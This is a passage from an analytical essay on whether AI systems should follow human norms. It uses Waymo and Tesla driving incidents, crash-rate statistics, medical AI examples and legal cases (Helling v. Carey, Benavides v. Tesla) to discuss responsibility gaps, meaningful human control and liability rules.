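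Anyone can find out what people usually do by watching them, and can look up the rules in statutes, licence conditions and professional codes. Whether conduct is justified is harder to establish, because it depends on whether the people affected would have good reason to accept it. Usual practice, the rules and justified conduct coincide at a red light, where drivers stop, the law requires them to, and everyone who uses the junction has reason to want them to. In other situations, the three can differ.

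| Conduct | Do people usually do it? | Do the rules allow it? | Can the driver justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling through an empty all-way stop at 5 mph | Often | No | Perhaps, if the view is clear |
| Keeping to a 65 mph limit while other traffic does 75 | Seldom | Yes | Yes, though the gap in speed adds some risk |
| Crossing a solid centre line to give a cyclist room | Often | Depends on the place | Yes, if the road ahead is clear |
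| Driving past a school bus that is letting children off | Sometimes | No | No |

A network trained on recordings of human drivers will tend to learn what people usually do, while engineers who program a car from the traffic code will get behavior closer to what the rules require. Neither method guarantees justifiable behavior.

### Driving the way people drive

Self-driving cars that follow the law strictly can fit badly into traffic. In 2009 a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other cars to stop completely, and their drivers kept edging forward. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, a senior engineer on the project that later became Waymo, said its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when the traffic around them was speeding, because driving much more slowly than everyone else can be dangerous. Waymo now says it designs its cars to follow the limit.

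Until a recall in early 2022, Tesla's test software let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if the roads had limits of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many people drive like this, and most of them check less carefully. NHTSA objected that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash, and Tesla switched the feature off in nearly 54,000 cars.

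Tesla's best defence was that the conditions made its rolling stop a careful version of an ordinary habit. The weakness in that defence is that the conditions depended on what the software detected. A full stop gives the software another second or two to notice a pedestrian it has missed, so the rule helps most when the software has wrongly judged that the conditions are met. The police also mostly ignore a single driver who rolls through a stop sign, but Tesla had made the habit a policy for a whole fleet, which the regulator could not comfortably ignore.

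In 2025, riders and reporters noticed that Waymo's cars had become pushier in San Francisco, changing lanes more readily and moving off sooner. The company described this driving as confidently assertive and said a busy city required it. Much of it is legal, since the law seldom specifies how large a gap a merging driver should wait for. A car that never edges forward at a crowded junction also blocks everyone behind it. Copying human drivers is sensible when the rules allow it and other drivers expect it, but it is harder to defend when the assertive move breaks a rule that protects people outside the car.

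### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. On September 22, 2025, in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street on the right of such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened an investigation in October. It thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, since Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week.

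In Austin, the school district's cameras recorded more Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes a letter from the district describing a car that drove on "while the student was still in the road".

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way.

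Getting out of a bus's way is normally good manners, but a person who had stopped for the children would know that this courtesy didn't apply. The bus has stopped to let children off and isn't waiting to pull out. Some of them may cross the road in front of it, and the bus hides them until they step out. A driver who understands this doesn't need to be told which of the two rules comes first.

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues use a care robot for people with mild impairments to show how easily two reasonable rules can conflict. One rule requires the robot to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids it to call for four minutes after a fall if the person doesn't want help. If the alarm sounds one minute after such a fall, the robot must call by the third minute but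 may not call before the fourth. Software can check written rules for such conflicts, and people could resolve this one by shortening the ban to one minute. The problem with Waymo's features was harder to find in advance because they had worked together without trouble until a change to the predictions made them conflict.

Waymo sent out a fix between November 5 and 17, 2025, and on December 10 filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but that the Austin school district recorded five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the day. By late January, the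 district had counted 23 violations, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any of the Atlanta violations happened before mid-September, the faulty release can't explain them.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters reported that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true because the violations had more than one cause. In January, for example, at least one car started moving because a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Fixing one cause would leave the others in place until somebody found them.

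Human drivers do not set a good example here, and five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo in January. Using a 2023 survey of school bus drivers, state school transportation directors estimated that Americans illegally pass school buses about 43.5 million times a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is one illegal pass per 74,000 miles. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026. Even if only a quarter of those miles fell in the months when the 23 violations happened, Waymo's rate would be one per 230,000 miles, about a third of the human rate.

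That comparison is rough, because the bus drivers reported whatever they saw all over the country, and the Austin count depends on which buses had cameras. But it makes Waymo's claim to do better than people at least plausible, and it explains why the company's safety board looked at human passing rates before deciding on the recall. The board was right to recall the software anyway, because people's usual behaviour doesn't excuse a fault that engineers can find and repair.

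### Cones and a police traffic break

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* (2026). In CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said his car sped up among the signs and flashing lights, with police behind it.

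Waymo paused freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that no repair was ready at that point, so Waymo limited freeway driving while engineers worked on one. According to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Freeway rides resumed in July.

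On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which an officer drives ahead of traffic with lights flashing and weaves across the lanes to slow everyone down and empty the road ahead. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to hold it back.

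California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) of the Associated Press reported that the ban covers both testing and passenger service until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults. Waymo described the episodes as largely isolated and pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Route 101, but it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

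People read both scenes by working out what somebody else is trying to do. A row of cones has gaps wide enough for a car, but a driver treats it as a wall because someone put it there to keep cars out and there may be workers behind it. The weaving patrol car is less familiar, but almost any driver, even one who has never seen a traffic break, would infer that a police officer who keeps moving into their path doesn't want to be overtaken. Software that treats the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle with an empty road beyond it might well give the best score to a path around it. This explanation is a guess, though it fits Waymo's account of the construction zones, where the software may have given so much priority to avoiding other hazards that it drove into the closure.

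Drivers crash into construction zones too, often when drunk, distracted or speeding. None of these causes applied to the Waymos, and an attentive learner driver would be unlikely to make their mistakes. These incidents are therefore the best evidence from the road for the fourth premise. The cars departed from what people usually do, broke the rules and acted in ways that could not be justified, and they did so again after the company thought it had dealt with the problem. The premise also requires that harm follows, but no harm from these failures has been recorded so far.

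### What the crash rates show

Crashes are the obvious test of whether departures like these make the cars dangerous overall. Waymo's latest comparison, published in September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a person at the wheel, up to the end of June, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

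| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Three crashes is a small number, but the gap is too large for luck to explain. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is about 85% to 99% below the human figure of 58, if that figure is right.

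Waymo calculated the human crash rates from police crash records and traffic counts in the same cities. It counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas driverless car companies have to report theirs. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower. Waymo did not make this correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

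Waymo did the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution. However, it uses the crash reports that federal rules require and publishes a list of them, so others can repeat the calculations, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer-reviewed. The insurer Swiss Re found similar results in studies with Waymo researchers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

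Outside analyses have mostly found limits to Waymo's safety figures rather than overturning them. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, analysed the federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. Quartz reports analysts' warnings that the cars stay on city roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge. Safety advocates quoted by Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, object that driving without passengers lowers the injury count. This is a fair point, but airbags also inflate in empty Waymos, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

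The more important limit is what the figures cover. They exclude freeways, so they contain nothing about the driving that California banned. They also count only crashes, which leaves out the school bus violations because no car hit anyone. Low crash rates on city streets are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer there than the human drivers they replace, but they don't address a regulator's questions about construction workers on Route 101.

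### Why 275 million miles

The figures also don't separate deaths from serious injuries. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to give a result for deaths alone. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed why in 2016 with a simple calculation based on the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Suppose that a fleet is exactly as deadly as that, and that deaths come at random at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of no deaths at all in n miles is then

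e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, the tester wants a record that a fleet this deadly would achieve no more than 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet passes the test if it drives 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the fleet has to drive farther, because the tester must then rule out that the fleet is deadlier and was lucky to have only one.

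| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Kalra and Paddock argued in 2016 that test fleets had little hope of driving these distances. Waymo now drives about four million miles a week and covers 275 million in about 16 months. But two people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Nothing suggests that the Waymo caused either death, but a count that ignores fault has to include both, as Waymo's other counts would. With two deaths, the cars need to drive 578 million miles, which they would reach around the end of 2027 at the present pace if nobody else died.

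Passing the test would show less than it seems to, because the national death rate changes from year to year and includes rural highways and freeways, which are unlike the streets Waymo drives. At the 2023 rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance required for a clean record drops to 238 million miles. The test also rules out only that the cars are worse. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, since the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the count. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means 8.8 billion miles. Researchers therefore rely on serious injuries, which are common enough to count.

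### The average driver and the careful one

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is a norm in the sense of what people usually do. Beating it is enough to reduce the number of people hurt, but a court would not excuse a crash because the average driver also crashes.

British law holds drivers to a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver. A person commits careless driving by falling below that standard and dangerous driving by falling far below it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act's test for self-driving also covers whether a vehicle can travel legally, meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.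 A fleet that kept illegally passing school buses could fail that test even if it never hit a child.

The software's advantage over human drivers depends on which human it is compared with. Waymo's researchers simulated 16 situations from real fatal crashes, putting their software in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. They also simulated an idealised human who is sober and always watching the danger. The software avoided the crash in 12 cases and the idealised human in 10, a much smaller advantage than the reductions in the table above.

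The Waymo that hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows a problem with even the careful-driver comparison. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the same starting speed, but a careful driver who saw children arriving at school beside a double-parked car might already have been going more slowly. Braking reduced the square of the car's speed by about 253 (17² − 6²), so a car that began braking at the same point from about 16 mph (16² = 256) would have stopped at or just about at the child, and from 15 mph it would have stopped short. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car's driving was justifiably cautious so near a school, even though it had kept to the speed limit.

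In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. This comes close to making the profession's custom the standard. The House of Lords limited the rule four decades later in *Bolitho*, holding that the opinion must also stand up to logical analysis.

In the 1960s, eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma because it is rare at that age. Barbara Helling had seen the same specialists for years before they tested her at 32, and by then she had lost much of her sight. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington accepted that they had followed their profession's custom but still found them negligent, because the test was cheap and harmless. Many doctors thought the ruling unfair, and the state legislature tried to reverse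 it. But its reasoning about norms is hard to fault. An entire profession can be wrong, so a diagnostic program that does what most doctors do has not yet shown that it meets the standard patients are owed.

### Whether being different is itself a harm

Some defenders of the concern argue that departing from human conduct does damage even when no single act is dangerous, because people on a road coordinate by predicting one another. A pedestrian steps out because a driver has slowed the way drivers do when they are giving way, and a car that slows for some other reason can mislead her. On this view, a machine that doesn't follow the habits people share puts others at risk, however well it drives by other measures.

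Harm from unexpected braking should show up in front-to-rear collisions, because a car that brakes when nobody expects it to gets hit from behind. Waymo improves least on human drivers in this category, and Hawkins reports advocates' complaint that about 80% of its crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with 30% for human drivers. However, a car that has nearly stopped causing other kinds of crashes would be expected to have a high share of these. In an ordinary front-to-rear collision, one car hits another, so each role makes up roughly half of the 169 injury crashes expected from human drivers. A car that never ran into anyone, and got hit as often as everybody else, would have about 85. Waymo had 88. Even if every one of those was a car running into the back of a Waymo, its cars were being hit about as often as ordinary ones. So Waymo's odd braking, if it is odd, doesn't seem to be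 doing much harm on city streets.

The argument from repetition is stronger. Human errors are partly independent. If seven drivers each had a one in ten chance of misreading a row of cones, and their errors were fully independent, the chance that all seven would misread it would be one in ten million. The real odds are higher because people follow the car in front. But seven Waymos run the same software, so if one misreads the cones, the next probably will too. The September 2025 release gave the whole fleet the same fault within weeks, whereas a new driver's bad habit endangers only the people that driver meets.

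Identical software also has an advantage, since one good update improves every car at once, which nobody can do for human drivers. This advantage depends on whether the update works. Whether the school bus repair worked is still in dispute a year later, and the construction zone repair evidently failed. A company can reasonably ask for credit for fleet-wide repairs once it has shown that it can tell when one has succeeded.

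The main objection to treating human norms as the standard is that many of them are bad. Speeding is normal, and it contributes to about 29% of American road deaths. Unequal medical care is also common, and a program can reproduce it, as one did by predicting patients' costs instead of their illness. Nobody should want a machine to match these habits. A driverless car that keeps to the speed limit departs from what people do, but other drivers can complain only that it slows them down.

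In diagnosis, an AI may be useful precisely because it departs from custom. Radiologists grade knee arthritis with a scale that dates from the 1950s, and Black patients often report more pain than their grade would predict. Some doctors attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network on knee X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's scores accounted for 43%. Some of the extra pain had a source visible in the X-rays that the standard scale missed.

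Being unusual is much less of a drawback in a diagnosis than in a car's driving. Drivers need to predict what a car will do within a second or two, but nobody needs to predict a diagnosis, and an unusual one can wait for a blood test, a second scan or another opinion. But being unusual doesn't make a diagnosis better. Like the knee network, the model that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk contradicted what doctors believed, and acting on it would have killed people. The difference is that Pierson's team checked the knee network's scores against the patients' pain, which was what they cared about, and not against a proxy.

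## Who answers when no person was in control

When a machine departs from human norms and someone gets hurt, people want somebody to answer for it. The usual candidates are whoever was using the machine and the company that made it. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that blaming either of them may be unfair if the machine learns. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame, because nobody had enough control or knowledge. The argument has five steps:

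1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the user by specifying what the machine will do. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are to blame. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its maker can't predict what it will do. The user can't either, and may be unable to supervise it because it works too fast or has better information.
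4. Some harms therefore come from behaviour that neither the maker nor the user could have foreseen or prevented.
5. Society won't give these machines up, so it has to deal with harms that are nobody's fault.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it sometimes wrongly reports cancer in healthy people, who then suffer needless fear and expense. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, who chose the less dangerous mistake. Having a pathologist confirm each result would put a person in charge, but a clinic with a pathologist wouldn't need the program.

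The third step fits today's machines less well than it seems to. Most medical AI products stop learning before they go on sale, and driverless cars change mainly when their company updates their software. The fault that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses came from an update that Waymo chose to install. A weaker version still holds, because nobody can predict every mistake a trained network will make, even one that has stopped learning.

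Developers can still measure how often a network makes errors. Matthias dismisses this knowledge in a footnote, arguing that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but people often deserve blame for harm they could foresee only as a statistic. A brewery that knows one bottle in 10,000 will burst can't tell which customer will lose an eye, but it is still to blame if better glass would have cost a penny. The makers of IDx-DR were in a similar position when they released a program that missed about 13 in 100 cases of diabetic eye disease. Whether they deserve blame for a missed case depends on whether releasing the program was reasonable, and it probably was, given how many patients never see an eye specialist.

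### Blame, explanation, prevention and payment

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers several things and that Matthias dealt with only one of them, culpability.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, because of what one intended, knew or controlled | No individual could have predicted or prevented an avoidable crash |
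| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for her own diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public officials explaining their actions to the public | An agency relies on a private company's system that outsiders can't easily examine |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and protect shared values | Engineers or managers think only about the technical benefits |

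Legal liability, the duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, often follows blame but does not always require it. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if the company was careful.

A company can be held accountable for what it tells regulators about a crash, separately from how its car drove. After a crash in San Francisco, Cruise left out of a report to NHTSA that its car had dragged the pedestrian. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 for that offence.

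Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that gaps in blame existed before machine learning. Political theorists use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where large organisations can do harm through many small decisions, none of them bad enough to blame anyone for. A partly automated car increases the number of parties involved. They include the driver, the carmaker, separate suppliers for the digital systems and the machine learning, the drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and issue licences.

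Uber's crash in Tempe fits this description much better than Matthias's. Engineers, not a learning machine, chose the one-second braking delay, and managers chose to put a single operator in each car.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a woman has a mammogram at a clinic that uses AI as the Swedish trial did. The program rates the mammogram as low-risk, and the one radiologist who reads it clears her. A year later she finds a lump, and a small tumour turns out to have been visible on the original image.

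The miss alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong, since even the Swedish system missed about one cancer in five. The radiologist is to blame if a careful reader would have seen the tumour and she barely looked because the program had marked nothing. The clinic is to blame if it never checked whether the program worked on its own scanners, or if it gave her so many images that nobody could have read them properly. The developer is to blame if it knew that the program did badly on dense breast tissue and kept quiet. More than one of them can be to blame.

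If none of them is true, nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame when two careful radiologists miss a tumour without AI. But AI makes it harder to find out whether anyone is to blame. The patient can't see the program's error rates or the clinic's monitoring records, and her doctor may not be able to explain why the program gave a low score. She may most urgently want an explanation of what happened, and she may also need money for treatment, but an apology from a blameworthy doctor would give her neither.

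### Blaming the nearest person

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for the Tempe death. The following year a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

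The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the operator's position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. In a 2019 paper, Elish applied the idea to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. The pilots received much of the blame, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice at handling such a failure.

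The Tempe operator only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a machine they had little control over, because she could have stopped the car if she had been watching. It was fair to blame her, but unfair that she was the only one to face criminal charges, since Uber's own choices had made a lapse like hers likely.

The remote worker who gave a Waymo in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus may be a purer example, if the picture on the screen turns out to have been poor. Doctors could become another. A hospital that justifies its AI by saying a doctor checks every result is relying on a check that doctors often fail to make in experiments, and it leaves the doctor responsible for the mistake. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an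 AI had flagged it. This gives doctors a legal reason to agree with the AI even when it raises a false alarm.

### How a Florida jury divided the fault

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

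In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies that the jurors put the total harm at about $129 million. They added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

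McGee could steer and brake. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, a fact Tesla relied on heavily. But Tesla knew more than he did about what Autopilot could not handle, and it could have stopped the system from working on roads it was not designed for. Each party had part of the control and part of the knowledge. Matthias's argument treats control and knowledge as conditions a person either meets or doesn't, but jurors can assign each party a percentage of the fault, and here they divided it between McGee and Tesla.

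Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The family's lawyers told that court that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending when that article appeared on November 9.

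Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal argue that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the summary of their brief on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). This argument relies on industry custom, so it has the same weakness as the eye specialists' defence in *Helling v. Carey*. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would cut the punitive award to about $128 million and Tesla's total damages to about $170 million.

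An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied in a brief that liability rewards companies for making safer products, according to Curley (2026) in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. The lawyers have an interest in large awards, but the deterrence argument is reasonable, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might treat $43 million as a running cost.

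### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have demanded "meaningful human control" since the early 2010s, without agreeing on what it means. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it.
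- **Tracing.** Its conduct can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

The account draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who also inspired Matthias's idea of control. On their theory, people have the control that responsibility requires if their actions come from a process of their own that responds to reasons. A driverless taxi could therefore be under meaningful human control with nobody aboard. A car with a driver could lack that control if the driver misunderstands what the software can do.

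A taxi that slows down for a child near the kerb passes the tracking test in that situation, because it responds to the reason any careful driver would have to slow down. The Waymos that drove into a closed stretch of Route 101 failed the test, because they did not respond to the reason for the closure.

Tracing is harder to judge. Neither the passenger nor a remote worker answering one question understands the software. The best candidates are the people who approve each software release, such as the members of Waymo's safety board. They knew that a release could contain a fault, but presumably nobody knew that the September 2025 release would make cars drive past school buses.

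A sensible standard for tracing is that somebody should know the main ways the cars fail, have good evidence about how often they do, and have the authority to take the fleet off the road. Requiring someone to foresee each fault would rule out every complicated machine, including airliners, while a general awareness of risk is so weak a requirement that any executive who signs a form would meet it.

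Critics raised a deeper problem for tracking in 2025. Human reasons often don't settle what a system should do. Of the two ways of passing a cyclist described earlier, manoeuvre A had the lower total risk and manoeuvre B spread the risk more evenly, so there are good reasons for each. A car that always chose A and a car that always chose B could both be responding to every relevant reason, so we can't use tracking to determine which of them people control. If the developers break the tie by setting a weight, the car tracks their reasons, which the cyclist may not share.

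The objection holds in cases like this, but tracking is still useful. No reasonable person wanted a taxi to drive into a construction zone, so tracking rules that out. When reasons don't settle the question, somebody still has to choose, and it is important that an identifiable person made the choice openly and can defend it. Tracing therefore matters more in close cases.

### Whether there is a gap at all

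Sceptics think there is no responsibility gap. Either the people who released a machine took an unreasonable risk and are to blame, or the risk was reasonable and the harm was an accident, which is nothing new. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Sceptics can argue that a crash caused by well-tested software is no more troubling.

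Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2016. They held that the crucial moral question is whether a technology distributes risk fairly, and that it matters much less whether someone is to blame for each death. This seems largely right for driverless taxis. If the taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do and don't push the remaining danger onto cyclists or children, it would be odd to ban them because some injuries are nobody's fault.

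Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that such sceptics underestimate how much AI changes. Opaque systems make it harder to show that anyone intended, foresaw or controlled a harm, so more people will have a good excuse, and people who expect to have an excuse take less care. Victims are also less likely to get compensation, and people whose anger has no proper target may turn on a scapegoat. The reply is strongest for the many-hands cases, because the sceptics' view that a harm comes from either an unreasonable risk or an accident assumes that somebody weighed the whole risk, and it's not clear that anybody did in Tempe.

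Lawmakers can decide in advance who pays for the harm. Some companies have volunteered to pay, including Volvo, whose chief executive said in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a diagnostic program does $300,000 of harm to patients each year, and that $40,000 of monitoring would reduce the harm to $200,000. The company running the program would save $60,000 by monitoring if it were liable for all the harm, but would have no financial reason to monitor if it were liable for none.

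| Rule | Does the company monitor? | Who bears the remaining $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays only if it was careless | Yes, because a court would find it careless not to | Patients |
| The company pays for all the harm (strict liability) | Yes, because it saves $100,000 by spending $40,000 | The company |

Both rules give the company a reason to take the precaution, but only strict liability compensates the patients. It also spares them from proving carelessness by a company whose records they have never seen. However, strict liability can penalise a safer machine. If doctors without the program would do $500,000 of harm a year and pay only when a patient proves carelessness, a program that does $200,000 of harm, all of which must be compensated, might cost more to run, and clinics might drop it.

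Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "legal solutionism" for the hope that new liability rules will settle the whole matter. Their criticism is fair but incomplete. Paying a patient doesn't explain what happened, and a company with insurance may feel less need to prevent the next mistake. But compensation matters a great deal to anyone who is badly injured.

### British, German and EU rules

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised self-driving car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. Prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", for how the car drives itself. That person must still take over if the car gives a proper warning, and has other duties such as insuring it. If nobody aboard is expected to drive, a licensed operator takes on these duties. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the injured person first and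 can then reclaim the money from whoever was at fault. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The immunity would not protect a driver like McGee, because a Level 2 car doesn't count as self-driving. The 2024 Act addresses cases like his by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it isn't authorised to.

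German law has long made a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, pay for injuries it causes, whether or not the keeper was careless. For cars that were driving themselves, parliament raised the limit on compensation for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million. A 2021 law then allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, as long as a human "technical supervisor" can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, so the job is much like remote assistance. Since the keeper owes compensation regardless, there is less need to find the supervisor at fault.

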